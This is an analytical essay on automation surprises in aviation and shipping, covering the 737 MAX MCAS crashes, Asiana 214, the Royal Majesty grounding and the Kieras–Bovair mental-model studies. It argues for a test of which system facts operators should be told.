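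On the last evening, the officers also misread the ship's surroundings. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, marking a wreck some 15 miles away. The glare of the setting sun kept him from confirming the buoy by eye, and he did not tell the captain that he hadn't confirmed it.

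The second officer, who took over at 8 p.m., never saw the next buoy, but he told the captain he had because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported high red lights to port, which ships in the proper lanes would not normally see, and later blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged both reports but did nothing. The depth alarm could have warned him up to 40 minutes before the grounding, but it was set to zero, the setting used in port.

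### Inattentive operators or a breakdown of coordination?

One explanation of these accidents is that the automation worked as designed and the operators failed to monitor it. John Cashman, Boeing's chief pilot on the 777 programme, told the Asiana inquiry that the crew is "ultimately responsible" for the flight's safe conduct, Claims Journal (2014) reported. Asiana acknowledged that the crew failed to monitor and maintain the airspeed, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED.

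The best evidence for this view is that both crews ignored warnings that required no knowledge of modes. A pilot does not have to understand hold mode to read an airspeed indicator, or to see the lights beside the runway turn red because the aircraft is too low. The second officer did not have to understand satellite receivers to report truthfully that a buoy was missing. The incident reports Trippe and Mauro studied also support this view. Of the 213 surprises with an identifiable source, 140 (66%) began with pilots' errors in operating the automation.

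Woods and Sarter attribute such accidents to a breakdown in coordination between people and machines, rather than to human error or too much automation, and argue that the two should be judged as one team. In their interviews, designers often responded to these accidents by saying that the system "performed as designed". Woods and Sarter think this response misses the point if the design predictably gives competent people a false picture of the system. They add that most such breakdowns end harmlessly because skilled operators compensate, so the rare accident is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

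The case for blaming the design is strongest where different people make the same mistake. On Asiana Flight 214, three pilots missed the autothrottle's hold mode, and investigators found that other Asiana pilots also had gaps in their understanding of the autothrottle. KQED reported that US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem before the crash. On the Royal Majesty, three officers and the captain missed the two labels on the GPS display over nine successive watches. One officer's carelessness can't explain that, but poor training might, since the officers had learned the system on the job from one another. The NTSB blamed both the training and the design.

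Trippe and Mauro also found that something outside the pilots' control had prompted 72% of the pilots' 140 errors. In 73 of these prompted errors, the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in most of the rest they were dealing with an equipment problem. Unprompted pilot errors account for only about 39 of the 213 surprises, or 18%. This makes simple carelessness a weaker explanation, but it doesn't show that the design was at fault. Following a controller's instructions is a normal part of a pilot's job, and the analysts had to infer many of the causes from the pilots' own accounts.

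Woods and Sarter also warn about hindsight. Reviewers who know how a flight ended can easily pick out the clue that mattered, while the crew had to find it among many others. This is a fair objection to some criticisms of the Royal Majesty's officers, such as the criticism that the chief officer accepted a radar echo that appeared at the expected time and place. It is a much weaker defense of the Asiana crew's decision to continue at 500 feet. Asiana had set the conditions for that decision in advance so that a busy crew could break off a landing without first working out what had gone wrong. The Royal Majesty captain's order to report a missed buoy served a similar purpose.

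The two explanations therefore fit different stages of the accidents. The design, together with poor documentation and training, largely explains how competent people ended up in a mode they did not know about, but it explains less well why they stayed there after the airspeed, the lights and the missing buoy had contradicted what they believed. Those clues were useful because they did not depend on the automation's indications of its own state. An operator who cannot be sure of the mode needs at least one such independent source, and a rule for acting on it when it conflicts with the automation, before finding out why they disagree.

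## What happened when Boeing 737 MAX pilots were not told about a flight control function?

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor set off a function called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training, making it an undocumented function, one that operators had no means of learning about. By the time of the second crash, pilots had received written instructions for dealing with it, but the crew still lost control. Telling pilots about MCAS earlier would probably have helped, but the second crash is good evidence that it would not have been enough.

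### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During development, Boeing found that the engines and their casings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. A wing that exceeds its limiting angle stalls and loses lift. Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to counteract the tendency. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives two reasons for MCAS. The rules did not allow the controls to get lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, and Boeing wanted the MAX to handle enough like the older 737 that pilots could switch without simulator training.

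MCAS acted on the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", its angle with a switch on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS used the same electric motor:

1. It started when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold.
2. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 degrees at high speed.
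3. When the measured angle fell far enough, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. If a pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped and reset. If the measured angle was still high five seconds after the pilot's input, it started again.

With a sensor stuck on a high reading, the third step never happened, and each correction by the pilot allowed another nose-down push. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately, so several could add up to much more. A pilot who left the trim switch alone would have had only one push to deal with. KNKT lists this as one of three ways out, but it requires the pilot to hold a heavy column without using the trim switch, which pilots normally use to relieve that force.

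KNKT puts the stabilizer's movement at 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second. At that rate, reaching the 2.5-degree limit takes just over nine seconds. The first activation on the October flight lasted about ten seconds and moved the stabilizer 2.3 degrees, from 6.1 to 3.8 units on the trim scale (one unit is one degree). These figures are roughly consistent, given that the limit falls with speed and the duration is rounded.

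Pilots could not reverse the trim as fast as MCAS applied it, because with the flaps up their trim switch ran the motor at the slower of its two speeds. In one exchange on the October flight, MCAS moved the trim about 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back 1.6 units.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Each sensor fed its own flight control computer, and the computer running MCAS alternated between flights, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft was powered up. One faulty sensor was therefore enough to trigger MCAS, but only on every other flight if the aircraft stayed powered on between flights.

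Boeing also had to disable an existing safeguard while MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts nose-down trim, but MCAS was meant to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling up. Pilots who had learned on older 737s that pulling back stops the trim therefore had a false belief about how the MAX would respond when they tried to override it.

### How MCAS came to be left out of the manual

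Boeing originally designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, with a limit of 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing decided to use it at low speeds as well and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not kept its certification documents up to date with these changes.

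JATR also found that MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew operating manual during certification. As a result, the FAA board that judges what training pilots need was not fully aware of the function. Boeing kept most operating procedures in this manual rather than in the FAA-approved flight manual, so it could change them without the agency's approval.

In March 2016, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, emailed the FAA asking to remove the flight control function MCAS from the manual and the training. He said it was transparent to the crew and operated only far outside normal flight. By "transparent" he meant what remote-handling engineers mean, that the user never notices the equipment. His request might have been defensible if MCAS had always worked. Congressional investigators later published the email.

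Boeing also had a commercial reason, because it wanted the FAA to require only computer-based training for pilots moving from the older 737, which would save its customers the cost of simulator sessions. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. According to the government, the two did not learn of the low-speed version until November 2016, months after the email, and then did not correct what the FAA had been told. The original request may therefore have been an honest mistake. A Texas jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

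The case against the company took longer. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal. The department then agreed not to prosecute, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025. Because there was no trial, Boeing's admission is the firmest legal finding about the omission. The FAA reversed its position on training when it let the MAX fly again in November 2020, and required simulator training for the pilots.

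### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Before certification, Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS ran when it shouldn't. It rated this failure "major" in normal flight, meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's work but was less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) sets out four assumptions behind the assessment:

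- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would immediately relieve any heavy control force, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration.
- Pilots would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing used these assumptions on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. KNKT adds that Boeing followed guidance that assumed the crew would respond within three seconds.

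To check the rating, Boeing put pilots in an engineering simulator and moved the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have. The pilots could see the trim wheels turning, feel the column get heavier and watch the nose drop. A failed angle-of-attack sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and messages that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree, but the test included none of these warnings. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. In flight, a crew would face the warnings as well as the movement, and on all three flights described below the warnings came first. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect the pilots' response.

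It is unclear how much of the stronger MCAS the pilots tried. According to one passage of KNKT's report, they evaluated the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it "minor". According to another, Boeing simulated only the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. The NTSB understood that pilots had repeated the evaluation after the change.

Boeing's analysis had a clearer gap in how it treated repeated MCAS activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilot would trim out each nose-down push before the next. If the pilot trims out only part of each push, the remainder adds up until pulling on the column can no longer hold the nose up.

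The "major" rating also made it acceptable to rely on one sensor. According to KNKT, a major failure is allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in ten million, which generally requires two sensors. KNKT estimates that the sensors on the MAX failed about once in a million hours, but this estimate is very rough because it is based on one failure in a small fleet. Boeing's figures for the whole 737 family, 25 stick-shaker events in more than 240 million hours, come to about one in ten million hours, excluding any unreported failures. By either estimate, the sensor was reliable enough only if pilots would respond as Boeing assumed.

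### The crew who stopped MCAS without knowing it existed

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta with a newly fitted left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft left the ground and continued throughout the flight, which lasted about 96 minutes. The captain compared the displays, decided that his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were working correctly.

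After the flaps came up, a third pilot in the cockpit's spare seat warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was heavy. The captain noticed that the stabilizer moved nose-down a few seconds after each of the first officer's trim inputs. After the third time, he treated it as a runaway stabilizer, a failure in which the trim motor runs without a command. Pilots of the 737 memorise a procedure for this failure. He moved the two cutout switches, which disconnect the motor, and the unwanted trimming stopped.

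A few minutes later he switched the motor back on. The nose-down trim returned almost immediately, which showed, whether or not he meant it as a test, that the motor was driving it. He switched the motor off again and left it off, and the crew trimmed by hand with the wheels beside their seats.

He still had the wrong explanation. His report to the airline described the speed trim system, an older function that pilots did know about, as "running to the wrong direction". The cutout switches worked anyway because they stop all electric trim, whichever system is causing it.

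The crew had some advantages. The third pilot could watch the flight path, the captain could look for a cause while the first officer flew, and an engineer had told the captain before departure that the sensor was new. The crew pulled on the column within two or three seconds, much as Boeing expected, but KNKT found that, even with these advantages, they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem.

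The captain's incomplete understanding mattered more after landing. He told the engineers about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but not about the stick shaker or the runaway stabilizer, and the cutout switches were back in their normal position. The engineers flushed the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. According to KNKT, the captain's report was incomplete because he did not see how the symptoms were connected.

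Boeing had intended every MAX to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but a software error limited the message to aircraft with an optional indicator. Only about 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety and scheduled the correction for 2020. KNKT thinks the pilots would most likely have recorded the message in the log if it had appeared, and that this would have led the engineers to check the sensor.

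### The crew who countered it more than 20 times

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, with a different crew and 189 people on board. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous day's problems. The stick shaker started at takeoff again. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's radar took it from the aircraft's own transponder. The answer was therefore no more independent than the positions that the Royal Majesty's officers copied from their receiver.

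MCAS first activated when the crew retracted the flaps. The captain asked for flaps again, and once they were extended further, the long nose-down inputs stopped. Nearly two minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, without any recorded discussion, and MCAS resumed. Extending the flaps had stopped MCAS, but the crew could not have learned this from their manuals.

For a little over five minutes after that, the captain held the aircraft more or less level. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations in this period, and he or the first officer countered each with nose-up trim. Meanwhile the first officer worked on the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he began reading nearly four minutes after the captain first asked for its memorised steps. Air traffic control added to the crew's workload with eight heading changes, since the crew had reported a flight control problem but had not declared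 an emergency.

The captain then asked the first officer to take over. He didn't mention that he had been trimming almost continuously, and the first officer, who had been busy with the checklist, trimmed much less. The recorder shows the following exchanges after the handover:

| MCAS ran for | Trim position reached (units) | First officer's pull on the column | He then trimmed nose-up for |
|---|---|---|---|
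| 8 seconds | 3.4 | not listed | 1 second |
| 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb | 5 seconds in all |
| 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb | 2 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb | 2 seconds |

The trim had been at 5.4 units, where zero is the full nose-down position. MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed it back up for about ten seconds, at a slower rate. His pull on the control column eventually reached 103 lb. The regulations allow for at most 75 lb, applied briefly with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute after the captain asked him to take control.

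The captain's flying fits Boeing's assumption that a pilot will trim away a heavy control force, but the first officer's does not. Neither pilot fits the assumption about memorised procedures, because after more than 20 activations they had still not identified a runaway stabilizer. KNKT notes that their training for the MAX had not covered the runaway stabilizer procedure again. The pattern of the trim may also have made the failure harder to recognise. Boeing expected pilots to recognise *continuous* nose-down trim as a runaway, but this trim stopped every time the captain pressed his switch.

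In the first section's notation, the crew could not get *P* right because they had no category for "MCAS is running". They had learned nothing that would have let them interpret the five-second pause.

KNKT also points to factors other than missing information. The first officer's training records already showed trouble with checklists and aircraft handling, and the captain's showed a need for better teamwork. KNKT could not establish why the captain said nothing about the trim. He may have been overloaded, unaware of how much he was trimming, or sure that the first officer would feel the need to trim.

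### The crew who had been told

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive for the MAX. It described the possible effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the trim switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Regulators elsewhere followed, but according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, they required airlines only to pass on Boeing's instructions, not to give pilots formal training.

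Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. Shortly after takeoff, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The stick shaker and the disagreement messages came on as they had on the Lion Air flights. The NTSB's account, taken from the preliminary investigation, continues:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS ran for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only part of the movement.
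2. MCAS ran again about five seconds after his input. This time he countered the whole push, but the shortfall from the earlier one remained.
3. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and evidently used them. MCAS could no longer move the stabilizer.
4. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so they had to keep pulling to stay level.
5. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder shows two very short nose-up inputs from the electric trim switch. They would have had no effect in cutout, so the crew had probably switched the motor back on.
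6. Five seconds later MCAS ran again, and the nose went down.

The crew identified the remedy, the cutout switches, within a minute of the first MCAS activation. Their difficulty was that the switches also disconnected their own electric trim, leaving only the hand-turned wheels (what else an override stops is the fifth item on the list in the first section). According to KNKT's summary of the preliminary findings, the crew confirmed that manual trim was not working. The wheels can become harder to turn as an aircraft flies faster, because the air presses harder on the stabilizer, and the engines had stayed at takeoff power.

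The order of actions was therefore critical. A crew that used the electric trim to rebalance the aircraft before moving the switches would have had little trimming left to do by hand. In its directive, the FAA mentioned using electric trim to relieve the forces before the cutout, but only as an option in a note, not as a step. The Lion Air 043 captain had also switched the motor back on, but he turned it off again as soon as the trim began to move.

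### Whose failure was it?

Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau published its final report in December 2022, blaming uncommanded MCAS inputs caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensor data, according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). The NTSB, which took part because Boeing built the aircraft in the United States, objected that the bureau had paid too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. It also complained that it could comment only on an earlier draft.

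In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB maintains that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. That is probably true, since a crew who reduced power, trimmed fully and then used the cutout switches could have kept flying. But it is hard to make this the main explanation, because the NTSB itself found in 2019 that pilots on all three flights had departed from Boeing's assumptions, and it cited a widely accepted principle that designers should limit the consequences of human error. The possibility of recovery is weak protection if none of the three crews responded in the way it required.

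Both sides had a stake in the findings. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the NTSB represents the country where the aircraft was designed and certified. Their factual accounts of the flight are closer than their dispute suggests, and they disagree mostly about which facts to call causes.

Indonesia's report spread responsibility more widely, identifying nine contributing factors. They range from the design of MCAS to the maintenance of the sensor, and one concerns the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* cites one of the investigators, Nurcahyo Utomo, as saying that the crash would not have happened without all nine. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, since nobody can rerun the flight with one factor removed. The Ethiopian crash also shows that a similar accident could happen without the maintenance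 errors, and after pilots had received instructions.

### How much would disclosure have changed?

Lion Air 043 is the best evidence against overstating the importance of disclosure. Its crew saved the aircraft by following a general procedure for a symptom, without needing to know the name or purpose of the function causing it.

Disclosure could have helped more on Lion Air 610. If the captain had known that MCAS would activate again five seconds after each trim input, he would have had a reason to stop countering it and use the stabilizer trim cutout switches. He could also have left the flaps down if he had known that MCAS worked only with them up. But the crew struggled with a checklist that was in their handbook while the control column was shaking and the controller was calling, so they might not have remembered a paragraph about MCAS that they had read once during a conversion course.

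Ethiopian 302 suggests that the written instructions sped up recognition. Its crew used the cutout switches in under a minute, while the Lion Air 043 crew needed several minutes and the Lion Air 610 crew never used them. The comparison is loose because the Ethiopian pilots also knew that a MAX had crashed four months earlier, which would make anyone quicker to suspect the trim, and they had a larger sensor error and no third pilot to help them. The instructions evidently did not give them a practised sequence of trimming first and then using the cutout switches, while controlling the speed throughout.

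Disclosure might have mattered most before any of these flights. Had the draft manual kept its description of MCAS, the FAA's training board would have had a reason to ask what the function did at low speed and what pilots should do when it failed. An airline that knew about MCAS might also have understood the Lion Air 043 captain's report of trim running the wrong way and grounded the aircraft. Both are guesses about how people would have used the information. The flights are evidence only of how crews responded with a bulletin or with no information about MCAS, because none of these pilots had practised an MCAS failure in a simulator.

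## Which facts about a system belong in its manuals and training?

A fact about a system is worth disclosing if an operator who knew it would act differently. Boeing should have told pilots about MCAS, but that doesn't mean makers should tell operators everything. An airliner has more functions than a pilot could learn, and most never require a pilot to make a decision. Makers and airlines have misjudged which facts would change what operators do, often because they thought only about the system doing its intended job.

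### Procedures or understanding

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes two opposite intuitions that people who write instructions tend to have. One is that operators need only procedures. Almost anyone can dial an overseas call without knowing how the telephone network works, and some large makers of word processors had apparently decided to leave such explanations out of their instructions. Engineering detail takes time to learn, and it can make the critical step harder to find in an emergency. The case of the Lion Air crew who stopped MCAS without having heard of it supports this view.

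The other intuition is that operators must understand the mechanism, because a procedure covers only the cases its author foresaw. Kieras and Bovair add that many of the word-processor users' mistakes seemed to come from not knowing how the system worked. Some pilots hold this view strongly. Tom Nekouei, vice president of the Southwest Airlines pilots' union, said that if a system on his aircraft has a function, "I need to know about it" (AviationPros, *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots*, 2024).

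Robert Mauro, who co-wrote the study of incident reports described earlier, takes a middle position. He argues in *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* that pilots don't need to know the engineering in detail, but they must know where the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are.

### What helped people operate an unfamiliar device

Kieras and Bovair tested the two intuitions with a control panel that had a power switch, a three-way selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The aim was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the steps by rote. The other half first studied how the device worked through a story based on *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a spaceship's weapon. Power flowed from the ship through a booster into a main and a secondary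 store, and the selector determined which store fed the weapon. This group also had a diagram and had to pass a quiz before starting on the procedures.

| | Taught how it works | Rote only |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |
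| Use of available shortcuts after a week | 48% | 16% |

People who learned the explanation spent about six minutes longer in training than the rote learners. They needed an average of 1,141 seconds to learn it and then saved about 760 seconds on the ten procedures. But they remembered more and were much better at skipping unnecessary steps.

Knowing how the device worked also failed to help with some malfunctions. When the weapon had failed, a lit indicator showed that the main store was working, so there was no point in trying the other one. Most people tried it anyway, and after a week only 11% of those who knew how the device worked handled this case correctly, compared with 21% of the rote learners. The explanation also seems to have encouraged one kind of mistake. Failing to press the firing button made up 28% of the errors among people who had studied the mechanism and 5% among the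 rote learners. Those in the first group who made this mistake had wrongly concluded that the device could not work.

In a second experiment, ten students had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. On the first run through the malfunctions, the five who had studied the mechanism tried an average of 9.2 control actions per case, and the other five tried 23.1. By their third run, the students without an explanation averaged 8.2. They had improved through trial and error, but a pilot on final approach doesn't have time to try 23 actions. Students in this group also said things like "It seems totally random", and some suspected the experimenters of tricking them. The Dutch pilots who often blamed their automation surprises on a malfunction may have reacted similarly.

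The *Star Trek* explanation had mixed a good story, some general principles and the details of what was connected to what. Kieras (1984), in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, separated them in an experiment with 30 students. Twenty learned which control governed which path of power, half with the story and half without it. Five read about the weapon's imaginary physics, including dilithium crystals and vector bosons, but nothing about the controls. The last five had no explanation. Students who knew the connections needed 6.3 actions per case, whether or not they had the story. Those who had read only the physics needed 17.7 and those with no explanation needed 24.3, but the difference between these last two groups could easily be chance because the groups were so small.

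The useful knowledge was therefore quite shallow. People had to know what each switch was connected to and what each light meant to infer the next step. Knowing why the weapon needed so much energy helped them little or not at all. This supports Mauro's position better than either extreme.

However, the box of switches was a poor stand-in for an autopilot. It did nothing on its own, nobody was in danger, and no participant had years of practice with it. Kieras and Bovair expected an explanation to be of little value once a procedure is well practised, and to help most with malfunctions, new goals and procedures not used for a long time. Those are roughly the situations in which pilots have to override their automation.

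Sherry, Feary and colleagues, in *Autopilot Tutor*, tried to bring this kind of teaching to airline pilots. They worked through the software of a real autopilot and extracted rules for what it does in each situation. For example, turning the wheel that sets the rate of climb normally changes how fast the aircraft climbs to the selected altitude. But if the autopilot has already begun to level off there, turning the wheel makes the aircraft fly away from that altitude, and nothing on the control panel indicates the difference. Pilots need to know that rule, but not the code behind it.

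Sherry and colleagues planned to compare their tutor with ordinary manuals in a test with airline pilots, but they report no results, so the tutor is promising but lacks evidence from working operators. They also report that when functions seemed too complex to teach, many airlines told pilots not to use them or taught only part of what the functions did. That is sensible for functions that stay off when nobody uses them, but some can be active even when no pilot has chosen to use them.

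### Three crews who each lacked a fact

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke loose and damaged the fans of both engines. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down. Pilots can often stop a surge by reducing power, and the captain pulled the right thrust lever back somewhat. But a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration was increasing the power on both engines. Both engines failed less than a minute after the surging began. The crew came down in a field, and all 129 people on board survived.

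Sweden's accident investigation board reported in 1993 that nobody at the airline knew the function existed. The manufacturer had designed it to return the engines to higher power if one failed during a takeoff in which pilots reduced power early to limit noise, a procedure Scandinavian Airlines did not use. The board thought that a careful reading of the manufacturer's manuals would have revealed the function, so part of the problem was that the airline did not pass on information it had.

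Knowing about it would probably have changed how the crew handled the right engine, because the captain was already pulling the lever back and would have had a reason to disconnect the autothrottle first. The effect on the left engine is more doubtful, because the pilots did not notice that it was surging, and the board found that they had no training in recognising or stopping a surge. The missing fact was useful only together with that training. It is also uncertain whether the damaged engines would have lasted long enough for a return to the airport.

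The Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam in 2009 did not know that their faulty left altimeter was still supplying the autothrottle. Because the altimeter showed minus 8 feet, the autothrottle switched to the mode for the last moments before touchdown while the aircraft was still nearly 2,000 feet up. The Dutch Safety Board's 2010 report found that Boeing's manuals for pilots did not explain the connection between the left altimeter and the autothrottle. A separate guide, which airlines use to decide whether an aircraft with a known fault may depart, warned against using the autothrottle for an approach if its altimeter had failed before the flight, but did not cover a failure in the air.

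The crew knew that the left altimeter was malfunctioning, but not that it was linked to the thrust. Knowing this kind of connection helped Kieras's students, and it would have given the crew a good reason to disconnect the autothrottle or at least watch the speed. The case for disclosure is stronger here than for the Swedish flight because this crew already knew about the fault. Even without knowing about the link, the three pilots could have noticed the falling speed, and their failure to do so contributed to the nine deaths.

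The same autothrottle could also undo a pilot's thrust change if it was left connected, and this mattered a few seconds later. When the stall warning sounded, the first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. The captain then took control, which apparently interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still connected, moved the levers back to idle. The levers were not fully forward until nine seconds after the warning began, which was too late. Most of the pilots in the 737-300 experiment had overlooked the same kind of behaviour when they described how they would abort a takeoff.

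The third example is much less serious. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Airways' *NTSB AS1282 Exams All 12 Door Plug Stops Failed* reports that the cockpit door flew open, struck the lavatory door and stuck, and that a flight attendant shut it on the third try. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said at a briefing that the door was designed to open in a rapid loss of pressure. The crew had not known this, and Boeing said it would change the manual.

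The pilots would have had to put on oxygen masks, descend and land in any case, so knowing the fact would not have changed their main actions, though it could have changed smaller ones. Since 2001, a cockpit door that bursts open might suggest an intruder, and a crew with no other explanation could lose valuable seconds considering that. The flight attendant might also have left the door alone until it was easier to close. These effects justify a sentence in the pilots' and cabin crew's manuals, but hardly a simulator session.

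### A test for disclosure

These cases suggest the following test. *Operators should learn a fact if, in some situation they could realistically meet, knowing it would lead them to a better action than their displays and existing procedures would.*

To apply it, a maker has to consider what happens when the function fails and what side effects it has when it works, as well as its intended use. The autothrottle's dependence on one altimeter matters to a pilot only when that altimeter is inaccurate. Automatic Thrust Restoration was active even though it seemed irrelevant to an airline that didn't fly the procedure it was for.

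If a maker foresees a situation, it can usually turn the fact operators would otherwise need to know into a rule tied to something visible, such as "if the radio altimeters disagree, disconnect the autothrottle". The strongest argument for procedures is that operators can apply a rule faster than they can work out what to do. The reason for the rule is still worth a line in the manual, because someone will eventually meet a case the rule doesn't fit.

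Where a fact belongs depends on how soon an operator would need it. A handbook is enough for facts that can wait until the operator turns to a checklist, but operators have to be trained on anything they would need within seconds, preferably through practice.

The test is open to hindsight bias. After an accident, almost any missing fact looks as if it would have prevented it, but the Swedish case shows how many other things may have to go right. The test also requires predicting how people will behave, which Boeing got badly wrong with MCAS. When a maker is unsure about a fact, it makes sense to include it in the manual, since a paragraph adds little to its length, but to be more selective about what takes up training time.

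### The engine device that can fill a cockpit with smoke

The test fairly clearly divides the facts about one recent system, the load reduction device in the 737 MAX's LEAP engines. When a bird strike or similar damage throws the fan badly out of balance, the device disconnects the fan from the shaft that turns it, to keep the vibration from further damaging the engine and aircraft. This also lets oil leak into the engine's compressor. *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains that smoke can follow because the compressor also supplies air to the people on board. The left engine supplies most of the cockpit's air.

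Mechanics' manuals described the device, but pilots' manuals did not. According to AviationPros, Boeing's reasons were that the device doesn't affect how the aircraft handles, that the crew can't control it, and that no procedure changes when it operates.

In March 2023 a Southwest Airlines MAX struck birds after leaving Havana, and smoke filled the cabin. In December 2023 smoke filled the cockpit of Southwest flight 554 from New Orleans. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes a thump at about 1,000 feet, violent shaking and a fire bell. The captain called for the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage. As the first officer began it, the white smoke became so thick that the captain could not see past him. They put on their masks and continued. The smoke began to clear rapidly after the first officer pulled the engine fire switch, which shuts the valve between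 the engine and the air supply.

Knowing about the oil leak would not have changed the crew's choice of checklist, because the captain had called for the right one before the smoke appeared. But they might have put their masks on sooner. The switch may not have stopped the smoke, because the valve also closes by itself when the engine's core slows below 62% of its rated speed. According to the flight recorder, this happened about 15 seconds after the bird strike.

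Another crew could be less fortunate, because EASA warns that if the damaged engine keeps running fast enough, the valve stays open until the pilots act. AviationPros reported that the checklists for engine failure, for smoke, and for fire or severe damage might then all seem to apply. Neither of the first two would stop the smoke at once, and the smoke checklist takes pilots through a series of possible electrical causes. Without a fire bell, a crew who didn't know that a damaged engine can fill the cockpit with smoke could well pick the wrong checklist.

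The risk of smoke therefore passes the test. Boeing's statement that no procedure changes overlooked the crew's need for a reason to choose the existing procedure. In February 2024 Boeing gave pilots that reason in a bulletin, telling them to treat smoke combined with an engine failure as severe engine damage. Pilots can follow that rule without knowing what a load reduction device is.

By this test, manuals and training don't need to explain how the device disconnects the fan. Pilots can neither start nor stop it, and knowing which bolts give way, or at what load, would not help them choose a checklist, fly the aircraft or clear the smoke. Boeing was right on this narrower point, and Nekouei's principle that a pilot should know about every system with a function is too broad.

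A possible exception is the device's effect on vibration, which it is designed to reduce. Heavy vibration is one of the signs that a pilot should use the severe-damage checklist, so pilots would need to know if the device worked quickly enough to make a wrecked engine feel only mildly damaged. The FAA told The Seattle Times, whose article AviationPros carried, that it had no evidence that the Southwest pilots were misled in this way, and the crew from New Orleans certainly felt the shaking. New evidence could still show that pilots need this information.

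### From the manual to the cockpit

Boeing also added the device to the pilots' operations manual and updated the emergency handbook. But in June 2025 the NTSB said it had talked to several MAX pilots and that some might not be fully aware of the two incidents, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*. Although these conversations were not a survey, the NTSB urgently recommended in *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* that the FAA ensure airlines tell their crews about the smoke and the right response.

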